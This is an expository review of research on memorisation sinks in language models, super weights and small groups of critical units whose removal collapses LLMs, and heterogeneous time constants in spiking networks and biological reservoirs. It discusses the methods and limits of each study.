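If sorting units after training works poorly, it may be necessary to separate them during training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted example-tied dropout to language models, which tend to memorise text repeated many times in their training data.

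They first showed why the usual approach of removing units after training can fail. They trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second dataset, the repeated stories had random strings attached. One method of finding and silencing the units responsible for memorisation removed the random strings with little damage to the model. It was much less effective on the ordinary stories, whose memorisation probably relies on the same units as the model's general language ability. Experiments with random labels or strings may therefore make memorisation look easier to isolate than it usually is.

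Strictly separating the two kinds of unit during training did not work either. When repeated stories changed only the memorisation units and all other text changed only the general units, the model became worse at predicting new stories. Silencing the memorisation units made its predictions worse still, because the general units had learned to work in combination with them.

Ghosal and colleagues instead let every story train the general units, which made up 70% of the units in the layers they modified. The rest formed a shared pool, and each story activated the same 30% of this pool each time it appeared. After training, they silenced the whole pool, which removed much of the memorised text but not all of it. The model's loss on the repeated stories, which is near zero when a model has memorised them, rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. It still predicted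 new stories about as well as an ordinary model.

The method also worked in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, where it closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. It requires a way to recognise repeated text, so that every copy can be assigned to the same units. It still worked when 10% of these assignments were wrong, but much less well when half were. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether deliberately searching for other inputs could make the models reproduce the stories, as it did with the images in Stable Diffusion.

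## How much can one parameter matter?

Some large language models produce gibberish if a researcher sets one of their billions of parameters to zero. Most parameters matter far less, and researchers can often delete a third of a model's weights with little effect. The few critical parameters seem to keep the model working rather than store what it has learned, though the evidence is indirect. They also seem to be poor targets for further training.

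### Estimating a weight's importance

Setting a weight to zero is like cutting a single synapse. You could measure each weight's importance by removing it and recording the loss, but a large network has too many weights for this. A quicker method uses the shape of the loss around the trained weight. If a weight $w$ changes by a small amount $\Delta w$, then

$$L(w+\Delta w)\approx L(w)+g\,\Delta w+\tfrac12 H(\Delta w)^2$$

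Here $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes with the weight. The slope should be close to zero at the end of training. Removing the weight changes it by $-w$, which then raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 Hw^2$. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed this estimate in 1989 in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two activities, each multiplied by a weight. The output is currently correct, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature for each weight is then the square of the activity it multiplies:

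| Weight | Activity it multiplies | Curvature | Estimated rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | ½ × 0.09 × 4 = 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 |

Removing the smaller weight changes the output by 1, while removing the larger one changes it by only 0.6. Measured by the squared change in output, the smaller weight is nearly three times as important.

In pruning, researchers delete the least important weights, train the remaining ones to recover, and repeat. They have often likened this to brain development, because young children have many more synapses than adults keep. The analogy is loose, since the curvature depends on the whole network's error and a synapse has no obvious way to measure that.

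Many researchers now delete the smallest weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that Jaiswal and colleagues could remove 30 to 50% of the weights in large pretrained models without retraining. In that range, deleting the smallest weights worked as well as methods that need much more computation.

The classical estimate treats each weight separately, but removing both weights in the example raises the loss by 1.28, not by 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68. It also assumes a small change, so it can be inaccurate when the removed weight is large.

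### Flat solutions and the rescaling objection

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that curvature also affects generalisation. In their account, flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, generalise better than sharp ones, where the same changes raise it steeply. One reason is that the best weights for new data probably differ slightly from those for the training data. If one weight is off by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when the curvature is 100 but by only 0.005 when it is 1. A flat solution also needs less precise weights, so it has a shorter description.

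Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised an objection in 2017. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the rescaled network must generalise equally well. But its curvature can be very different. Take a unit with an input of 1, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and use the same loss as in the earlier example. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 has this effect:

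| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | 10 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Curvature for the incoming weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature for the outgoing weight | 1 | 100 |
| Estimated importance of each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rescaling the weights by a larger factor would make the same network look even sharper, so curvature alone can't explain why one network generalises better than another. Rescaling doesn't affect the importance estimate, because the change in the squared weight cancels the change in curvature. Kuhn and colleagues measured prunability by removing random weights. Rescaling doesn't affect this measure either, since a weight of zero stays zero at any scale, but prunability predicted generalisation only moderately well.

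Dinh's objection also leaves open the weaker claim that, among the networks ordinary training produces, flatter ones tend to generalise better. That training may rarely produce such lopsided networks.

### One weight in Llama-7B

The most extreme evidence about single parameters comes from Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one of its weights, which they call a super weight, matters more than 7,000 other large weights combined.

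| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |

A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words. Removing the super weight multiplied perplexity by about 214. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical.

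The damaged model still did better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests, so Yu and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they describe its accuracy as no better than guessing. It scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options, and 56.1% on a test with two options. But on a test where it had to supply a missing word, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The super weight is in one of the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word or word piece at a time. Such a block calculates the activities of thousands of hidden units, then uses a matrix called the down-projection to turn them into a shorter list of numbers. A skip connection adds this list to a running total that passes from layer to layer. In Llama-7B, the super weight has its effect in three steps:

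1. In an early layer, one hidden unit becomes unusually active.
2. The super weight multiplies this activity, which makes one number in the block's output enormous.
3. The skip connections carry this number through the later layers at the same size.

For illustration, a hidden unit with an activity of 200 and a weight of 1.5 would contribute 300 to that number. A thousand other hidden units with typical activities of 0.5 and typical weights of 0.02, with random signs, would together contribute about 0.3. As in the classical estimate, a weight's importance depends on its size multiplied by the activity.

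Yu and colleagues call this enormous number a super activation. It appears in the same position whatever the prompt, and setting the super weight to zero shrank it by 75%. When they restored the super activation but left the super weight at zero, mean accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about two-fifths of what the model had lost. Perplexity fell only to 721, so the super weight must also affect the model in some other way.

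Removing the super weight made the model more likely to predict common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" about doubled, and that of commas rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", with a probability of 9%.

### What triggers the huge activation?

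Something earlier in the network must make the hidden unit so active. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced huge activations in six models to a single number in the input to one feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, this number was about 8.8 for the first word piece in a text, while every other number in that input was below 2 in size. The block's output then reached about 400.

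These texts were strings of randomly chosen word pieces, so the activation did not depend on their meaning. Mao and colleagues also fed the block lists of random numbers. The output spiked when they put the largest number in the critical position, but not when they put it in other positions.

The spike is so large partly because the block multiplies two weighted versions of its input together. For large values, its output therefore grows roughly with the square of the critical number. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of this growth passes through a single hidden unit. The unit's outgoing weights are concentrated in a few positions, so only a few numbers in the output become enormous.

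### How common are super weights?

Yu and colleagues found super weights in models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 families, with at most six in any one model. To locate them, they looked for a down-projection whose input and output both contained a huge activation. Subramanian and colleagues set the weights at these published positions to zero in five models, and the perplexity of all five soared. For five others they had no published positions, so they removed the two largest weights instead. Some of the results are:

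| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest weights | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest weights | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

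In OLMo-1B, removing two weights out of more than a billion increased perplexity 3,663-fold. In the five models without published positions for such weights, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that removing a few weights does not have such a large effect in all language models.

The test is not enough to support that conclusion. Yu and colleagues had already shown that Llama-7B still works without thousands of its largest weights, so a model unharmed by losing its largest weights may still have a super weight among the others. Llama-3.2-1B has the huge activations that super weights produce in other models. To find out whether it has a super weight, researchers would have to trace those activations to particular weights and remove them.

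A small experiment gives better evidence that super weights aren't universal. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each word piece to a few of many subnetworks. All the models had activation spikes, and Wesel removed the weights that seemed to cause them. Only Qwen3-MoE could no longer write coherent text; three others still could. Activation spikes therefore don't guarantee that a single weight is critical, though the method may have missed the weights that caused the spikes in those three models.

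The three super weights that Wesel found in Qwen3-MoE were in the same subnetworks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models lack super weights because their training spreads work across subnetworks, and that Qwen3-MoE allows more specialisation. Nobody has tested this by training models that differ only in this respect.

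### Small groups of critical units

A model without a super weight may still depend on a small group of units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a short text's numerical representation 100 times and ranked units by how much their activity changed. They then silenced units in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

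Every model collapsed after losing between 3 and 45 units. The models included versions of three of the five in which removing the largest weights had done nothing. But most of the critical units were outputs of a down-projection, and each such output in Llama-3.2-1B sums contributions from 8,192 weights. Silencing one output is a much bigger intervention than removing one weight, so these results don't show that the models have super weights.

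In two of the models, Qin and colleagues also silenced every possible combination of the four critical units they had found. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

| Critical units silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,586,000 |

Silencing these four units one at a time would reveal nothing unusual about any of them, yet the model collapses when all four are silenced together. This is an extreme case of the problem redundancy causes for single-unit ablations. Adding up the units' separate importance estimates would also fail to predict the collapse.

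The number of critical units varies between models and may also depend on how researchers search for them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe pictures in words. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed when they silenced four units in the down-projections of its language model, whether the pictures showed dogs, trains or pencil boxes. InstructBLIP collapsed only when they silenced between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the kind of object. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect on both models.

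InstructBLIP may be less robust than it appears from these figures, because Lu and colleagues ranked its units by activity multiplied by the slope of the loss, whereas they ranked LLaVA's by activity alone. Qin and colleagues found that ranking units by slope was a poor way to find critical ones, so a better search might have found a smaller critical group in InstructBLIP. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest possible group.

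By contrast, damage to the parts of LLaVA that process images removed much of the model's ability to interpret images but left it able to produce language. Lu and colleagues had to silence 17 to 30% of the units in its vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and perplexity still rose no more than about fivefold.

Models can also differ in how much they depend on a single position in the running total. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the most active position made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly, whatever the prompt, but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly.

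### Why important weights may be hard to train

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might seem an efficient way to teach a model a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B, using 2,251 training questions from ARC-Easy and testing on different ones. They froze all the other weights:

| What they trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.65% |
| 100 super weights | 25.30% |
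| 4,096 super weights | 26.30% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.18% |
| Low-rank changes to the attention matrices | 66.88% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so training the selected weights removed the model's ability to answer the questions. Training random weights improved it. The last method, LoRA, uses a small set of shared parameters to adjust every weight in a matrix together. Here it left the down-projections unchanged, so the model could learn the task without changing its super weights.

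Most of the 100 or 4,096 weights labelled "super weights" in the table were not confirmed as such, because Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they chose the weights by size or by activation spikes. The experiment shows that the choice of weights made a huge difference, but the result for random weights comes from a single run.

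Importance and trainability can differ even in a simple case. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, but weight A multiplies an activity ten times as large as weight B does. The slope of the loss is then ten times as steep for A, and the curvature is 100 times as great:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −2 | −0.2 |
| Curvature | 10 | 0.1 |
| Change in loss if removed | +7 | +0.25 |
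| Best possible change in loss | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Increase in the weight that achieves it | 0.2 | 2 |
| Change in loss if the weight increases by 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.09 |

Weight A is 28 times as important as weight B, but adjusting A can't reduce the loss any more than adjusting B can. Adjustments to A must also be much smaller, since one that helps at B overshoots at A.

This suggests that overly large steps could also explain the failed training. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their training runs, with a method that tends to give every weight steps of similar size. The selected weights might have been trainable with smaller steps. In one run, which also trained the weights' neighbours, the training loss rose from 2 to about 202, as you would expect if the steps were too large.

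However, the evidence for unusually high curvature is weak. Subramanian and colleagues compared candidate super weights with random weights in a small Qwen model. The theory predicted that the candidates would have about 100 times the curvature, but the average ratio was only 2.5. The median was 0.86, so more than half of the candidates had less curvature than their random counterparts. Repeating the training with several learning rates would be a more direct test.

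### Average damage and worst-case damage

Networks that generalise well usually tolerate the loss of random units, yet capable language models can depend on one weight. These findings are compatible because random ablation measures typical damage, whereas Yu's and Qin's groups looked for the worst damage they could do. Removing a random 1% of Llama-7B's weights has a 99% chance of leaving the super weight intact. Silencing a random 10% of the units in Llama-3.2-1B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting all four critical ones.

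The findings are therefore compatible, but they don't show whether generalising causes or prevents such weaknesses. Nobody seems to have compared super weights in language models that memorised to different degrees, as Morcos and colleagues did with image classifiers.

A part can also be necessary for a network to work without containing what the network has learned. Damage to a person's brainstem can cause a coma, but this isn't evidence that the brainstem stores their vocabulary. Super weights may play a similar supporting role, though this is an inference from several kinds of evidence.

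A super weight creates almost the same activation for every prompt, so this activation can carry little information about a particular question. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that later calculations turn word pieces with huge activations into nearly constant signals. These signals help create attention sinks, which are word pieces that receive a lot of attention from the rest of the text but contribute little meaning. Super activations may provide a fixed reference point that the rest of the model has come to rely on through training.

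Some knowledge also survives the damage. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly after its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on a multiple-choice test when it could no longer write a coherent sentence. In both cases, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it did not have to write anything.

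When Qin and colleagues silenced the critical units in three models with 70 billion or more parameters, all three scored zero on seven tests. At least one test was multiple-choice, and a model that had lost only factual knowledge should still have got some of its answers right by chance. The zeros suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers, so the scores don't show how much knowledge the models retained.

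Other results fit this account less well. Without their super weights, OLMo-1B and Mistral-7B fell almost to chance on ARC-Easy, even though they did not have to write their answers. Removing the weights may have erased the models' knowledge or scrambled it too badly for them to use. Restoring the huge activation in Llama-7B also recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and a fixed reference point can't account for the rest.

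None of these experiments separates generalisation from memorisation, because the researchers did not compare the damage on training text and new text. OLMo would be a good model for that comparison, since its training data are public. If removing a super weight raised the loss equally on both, the weight would probably support the model's processing in general. A much larger rise on new text would be the first sign that a single parameter contributes specifically to generalisation.

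## Do networks of more brain-like units generalise better?

Networks of spiking units, which imitate some of the behaviour of real neurons, do better on new sounds and gestures when the effect of an input fades faster in some units than in others. Much of this advantage disappears when researchers carefully tune a single rate of fading for all the units. The experiments also mostly compare spiking networks with each other, so they don't show that brain-like units generalise better than ordinary ones.

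### What the standard unit leaves out

A standard unit sends a number instead of a spike, keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and uses the same formula as every other unit in its layer. It also simply adds its weighted inputs together, whereas a real neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before they reach the cell body.

The leaky integrate-and-fire unit adds spikes and memory. Its state is a single number $U$, the counterpart of the voltage across a neuron's membrane:

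$$\tau_m\frac{dU}{dt}=-(U-U_0)+I$$

The input $I$ pushes $U$ up or down, and the other term pulls it back towards its resting value $U_0$. When $U$ reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and $U$ drops to a reset value. Without new input, the effect of an earlier input decays with time constant $\tau_m$, so a fraction $e^{-t/\tau_m}$ of it remains after a time $t$. After 50 ms, 0.7% remains if the time constant is 10 ms, and 61% if it is 100 ms.

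Units with different time constants respond to different timings. Suppose that the resting value is 0, the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike instantly raises $U$ by 0.6. The table shows how high $U$ gets after two incoming spikes:

| Gap between the spikes | Unit with a 10 ms constant | Unit with a 100 ms constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 1.09 (fires) | 1.19 (fires) |
| 20 ms | 0.68 | 1.09 (fires) |
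| 60 ms | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Together, the two units distinguish all three gaps. Two copies of the fast unit could only separate the 2 ms gap from the others, though different weights can partly make up for identical time constants. If each spike raised the second fast unit by 0.9, it would reach 1.02 after a 20 ms gap and 0.90 after a 60 ms gap, so the pair could again distinguish all three. But the margin at 20 ms would be only 0.02, which a little noise could erase.

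### Networks with varied time constants

In *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021) tested whether differences between units' properties help a network learn. Their networks had 128 spiking units with recurrent connections, which link units in the same layer so that activity can circulate. Each unit had a membrane time constant and a synaptic time constant, the second of which sets how quickly the current from an incoming spike fades.

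They used five datasets. Two came from still pictures, of handwritten digits and of clothing, which they presented as spikes. The third contained hand gestures filmed by a camera that outputs spikes. The other two contained spoken digits and spoken commands, converted to spikes by a model of the early auditory system. The time constants started out either all the same or varied, and training either left them fixed or adjusted them along with the weights. The table shows test accuracy in per cent:

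| Time constants | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, fixed | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Varied, fixed | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Same at first, then learned | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Varied at first, then learned | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

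On speech, the best networks scored 10 to 11 points higher than networks with identical, fixed time constants. For spoken digits, most of the gain came from learning the time constants, since varying them without learning added only 2 points. For gestures, the improvement came from movements that look alike but differ in timing, such as clockwise and anticlockwise circles. Results did not improve for handwritten digits, which contain little useful timing information.

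The clothing task seems to be an exception, because its data also came from still pictures but accuracy rose by nearly 8 points. The likely reason is that one run with identical time constants failed. The published accuracy for identical time constants is 80.1 ± 7.4%, while the margin for varied ones is only 0.1 points. Nine runs at 87.9% and one at the 10% expected from guessing would average 80.1%, with a standard error of 7 to 8 points. Varied time constants therefore probably made training more reliable on this task without making successful networks more accurate.

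Varying the time constants adds very few parameters. 128 units have 128 × 128 = 16,384 recurrent weights but only 128 membrane time constants, or 256 time constants including the synaptic ones. For spoken digits, varying the time constants increased the number of parameters by 0.23%. Doubling the number of units would quadruple the recurrent weights to 65,536 but only double the time constants.

### New speeds and the wrong settings

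Perez-Nieves and colleagues also tested a harder kind of generalisation, to speech at unfamiliar speeds. They trained networks on spoken digits stretched or compressed to a range of speeds similar to that of human speech, then tested them on speeds outside this range. With digits stretched to about four times their normal length, networks with varied time constants reached 47% accuracy, around 7% higher than networks with identical ones. Networks gained this benefit just from starting with varied time constants. Learning the time constants improved accuracy at the best speed but did not help further with unfamiliar speeds.

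This makes sense because the state of a unit with an 80 ms time constant decays about as much during a word stretched fourfold as that of a 20 ms unit does during the original. A network with a wide range of time constants already contains some units suited to slow speech. The result is also the study's clearest evidence that variety helps with generalisation itself, since the other tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data.

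The researchers also tested the effect of poorly chosen settings. They tuned the networks for speech at normal speed, then trained and tested them at another speed with the time constants fixed. Networks whose units all had the same time constant did much worse on slow speech. Those with a wide range of constants did well at every speed, though their best accuracy was slightly lower. Giving 5% of the units a long time constant of 100 ms produced results in between, so a few slow units can't replace a full range.

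In the other experiment, spiking networks trained with a different method learned to reproduce the call of a zebra finch. The researchers tuned the training settings for a network of 1,000 units and then changed the network's size. Large networks with identical time constants failed because their units fired at or near their maximum rate, but networks with varied constants worked at every size. These two experiments show that varied time constants make training less sensitive to its settings. They provide little evidence about generalisation, because every network was either tested at the speed it was trained on or had to reproduce a sound it had already learned.

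The learned time constants were also distributed much like those of real neurons, with many short ones and a few long ones. Perez-Nieves and colleagues compared them with measurements from 172 neurons in the mouse cochlear nucleus, 164 in the mouse visual cortex and 236 in the human temporal lobe. Training produced similar distributions whether the constants started identical or varied, so the shape did not simply come from the starting values. However, the range came partly from the design, as the researchers capped the constants at 100 ms because about 99.5% of measured neurons fall below that limit. About 5% of the units in the spoken-digit networks ended up at the cap.

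### Does the gain survive better tuning?

To find out whether variety itself helps, researchers need to compare it with the best possible shared time constant. Perez-Nieves and colleagues searched for one on the spoken digits, but later results suggest that their baseline was still low. Bouanane, Cherifi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of spiking neurons leakages and network recurrences on event-based spatio-temporal pattern recognition*, trained networks of 200 spiking units on the same data and tried much longer time constants. The table shows their test accuracy when all the units shared one fixed membrane time constant and had no synaptic one:

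| Shared time constant | Without recurrent connections | With recurrent connections |
|---|---|---|
| 14 ms | 38.24% | 44.67% |
| 140 ms | 65.75% | 78.34% |
| 420 ms | 75.06% | 82.72% |
| 1,680 ms | 76.50% | 83.41% |
| No forgetting | 78.36% | 77.93% |

The best recurrent network reached 83.41% accuracy, nearly 12 points above the 2021 study's network with identical, fixed time constants. When Bouanane and colleagues let each unit learn its own time constant, the best accuracy was 83.47%. The difference of 0.06 points is one or two spoken digits in a test set of 2,264 recordings. Both figures come from whichever of several settings scored best on the test set, so they slightly overstate accuracy on new recordings.

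Learned time constants helped more in networks without recurrent connections, where they raised the best accuracy from 77.20% to 79.84%. But units that never forgot reached 78.36% in the same networks, so the gain over the best simple alternative was about 1.5 points. Forgetting helped only when the data contained timing information and the network had recurrent connections. On handwritten digits, neither forgetting nor learned constants made much difference.

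These results also weaken the comparison with larger networks. Perez-Nieves and colleagues pointed out that their 128 varied units (82.7%) nearly matched the 1,024 identical units that Cramer and colleagues had trained with extra, altered examples (83.2%). The 200 identical units in the 2023 study did slightly better than both. The 2021 study used time steps of 0.5 ms and the 2023 study used steps of 14 ms, so better tuning may not explain the whole difference between their baselines.

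The best shared time constants were 420 ms or more, at least four times the limit that the earlier study had taken from measured neurons. If a network does best with time constants longer than those of almost any real neuron, the resemblance between learned and measured time constants is weaker evidence that the brain's mixture is the best one.

Varied time constants can still save the work of searching for good values. Bouanane and colleagues gave the units in one recurrent network random time constants and let training adjust them. The network reached 83.18% accuracy, almost as good as the best result from their search. With an additional synaptic time constant, though, the same approach gave 75.60%, about 7 points below the tuned network.

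### Other kinds of variety

Real neurons differ in more than their time constants. Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning in spiking neural networks*, varied three other properties: a constant input current to each unit, the strength of its coupling to the rest of the network, and how fully it resets after a spike. They used a more detailed spiking unit, whose tendency to fire also depends on its recent activity. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent over 15 runs:

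| What varied between units | Handwritten digits | Gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 44.0 |
| Input current | 90.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 48.5 |
| Coupling | 90.5 | 72.2 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| Reset | 90.4 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 47.0 |
| All three | 91.3 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 49.2 |

Every kind of variety helped, and speech again benefited most. On spoken digits, the three separate gains add up to 8.1 points, but varying everything at once added only 4.5, so the different kinds of variety apparently provide much of the same benefit.

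The most useful property was the constant input current, but ordinary networks already have an equivalent. A standard unit adds a constant to its weighted inputs, and standard training gives each unit its own value for it. The baseline is also low. Even with all three kinds of variety, accuracy on spoken digits was about 14 points below that of Bouanane's tuned network of identical units. Zhang and Cui acknowledge that their results fall short of the best spiking networks and attribute this mainly to their choice of unit.

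In another experiment they used reservoir computing, which leaves a network's internal connections fixed and trains only a linear readout of its activity. The network failed to reproduce a curve when all units were identical, but succeeded when any one of the three properties varied across units. However, every unit received the same signal from the rest of the network, so identical units would have behaved in nearly the same way and given the readout almost nothing to combine. Random or trained connections would also make the units behave differently, so this experiment exaggerates how much networks in general need varied units.

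### A better score or a smaller gap?

Test accuracy can rise while the generalisation gap grows. If variety raised training accuracy from 80% to 95% and test accuracy from 72% to 82%, the network would do better on new data, but its gap would grow from 8 to 13 points. The variety would have helped mainly by letting the network fit the training data better. The main comparisons in the 2021 and 2023 studies give only test accuracy, so the same could be true of their results.

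In the curve-reproducing task, Zhang and Cui found that variety improved performance more on the training data than on the test data, which they suggest may reflect some overfitting.

Theory also supports the idea that variety lets a network fit more. Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2023), in *Heterogeneous recurrent spiking neural network for spatio-temporal classification*, compare how well networks with identical and varied units separate their inputs. They record every unit's activity after each input as one column of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. A matrix with columns (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second column is twice the first, so any linear readout must give the second input twice the score of the first. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rank is 2, and a linear readout can give each input any score.

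Their theorem states that the rank with varied units is at least as high as with identical ones. If the rank equals the number of inputs, a linear readout can learn any labels for them, including random ones. The theorem therefore concerns a network's capacity, which doesn't determine whether it generalises.

Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay's claim about training data is more relevant to generalisation. They trained a network of 2,000 varied units with a local learning rule and a separate search for good settings, and it recognised 96.54% of the gestures in the dataset that the other studies used. They report that it performed about as well as spiking networks trained with backpropagation but needed fewer connections and less training data. Learning from fewer examples is an advantage in generalisation, but their network differed from those networks in its learning rule as well as in the variety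 of its units, so we can't attribute the advantage to variety alone.

All these studies compare spiking networks with other spiking networks. Bouanane and colleagues cite two comparisons with conventional networks, one on hand gestures and one on braille letters read by touch. The spiking networks used 30 and 500 times less energy but lost some accuracy, depending on the task. They ran on a specialised chip while the conventional networks ran on a small graphics processor, so the energy savings don't come from the units alone. A fair test of generalisation would train both types on the same recordings, with equal numbers of parameters and equal tuning effort, and report both training and test accuracy.

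### What dendrites could add

The spiking units in these studies have no dendrites, and each adds up all its inputs in one place. In a real neuron, a dendritic branch can respond more strongly to several inputs arriving together than the sum of its responses to each one alone, so an input's effect can depend on where it arrives as well as how strong it is.

Suppose a neuron should fire when inputs A and B are both active, or when C and D are, but for no other pair. A standard unit can't do this, much as a linear readout of colour and shape can't compute XOR. If the weights of A and B add up to more than the threshold, and so do those of C and D, then the weights of A and C or those of B and D must as well. A neuron can do it if A and B arrive on one branch, C and D arrive on another, and each branch responds only when both its inputs are active.

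Two standard units feeding into a third can do the same calculation, so ordinary networks have this ability too. Any benefit for generalisation would come from the restricted wiring. Ten standard units that each receive 100 inputs have 1,000 weights, whereas ten branches that divide those inputs among them have only 100 and can fit far fewer accidental patterns. That should help when inputs that belong together, such as neighbouring points in an image, share a branch. If the wiring separates them, the neuron may be unable to learn the rule.

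A convincing test of whether dendrites improve generalisation would compare a network that has them with an ordinary network whose connections are equally sparse. If the ordinary network generalised just as well, the benefit would come from having fewer connections rather than from the dendrites' branches.

### Living neurons as a reservoir

Living neurons combine spikes, memory, dendrites and natural differences. Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing*, used cultured neurons from the cortex of rat embryos as a reservoir. The neurons grew in four small squares joined by thin lines, to imitate the brain's division into modules. The researchers made the neurons sensitive to light so that light could carry the input signals, and measured activity with a fluorescent dye. They trained a linear readout on the activity of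 60 neurons in each culture, but did not train the connections between the neurons.

The main task was to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one". The researchers split each recording into 17 frequency channels and shone a spot of light on a different neuron for each channel, using a larger spot for a louder sound. The cultures kept some trace of an input for about a second, long enough for a short word. For each culture, the researchers used 14 presentations to train the readout and six to test it.

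They then trained the readout on one speaker and tested it on another of a different gender. As a control, they trained a readout directly on the light patterns, without any neurons:

| Test | With neurons | Light patterns only |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero" or "one", same speaker | 82.8% | not comparable |
| "Zero" or "one", new speaker | 64.1% | about 50% |
| Male or female, new word | 71.4% | about chance |

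Guessing gives 50% in each case. Readouts trained with shuffled labels also did worse than those trained with the correct ones, so the results with neurons were not due to chance. But Sumi and colleagues understate the loss when they say that switching speakers affected accuracy only weakly. Accuracy fell from 32.8 points above chance for the same speaker to 14.1 points above it for the new one, a drop of more than half. The task also involved only two words and two voices.

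The neurons seem to have helped by blurring the input. In the light patterns, the average distance between recordings was 1.76 for different classes and 0.20 within a class. In the neurons' activity, they were 0.98 and 0.82. The classes were much harder to separate, but a rule learned from one voice worked better on the other. Sumi and colleagues suggest that the neurons' noise works like the random changes that engineers make to training images to reduce overfitting, but they did not test this by varying the noise.

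The controls also don't show that the neurons had to be alive. An artificial network with random connections and similar noise might blur the input just as usefully, though not every reservoir would. In *Achieving liquid processors by colloidal suspensions for reservoir computing*, Fortulan, Raeisi Kheirabadi and colleagues (2024) used a liquid containing particles of a conductive polymer. Their system recognised ten spoken digits with an average accuracy of 82% when trained and tested on the same speaker. When it was trained on one speaker and tested on others, accuracy fell to 7.91%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The comparison with neurons is loose, because the tasks and inputs differed and Fortulan's group blamed the poor result on having too little training data.

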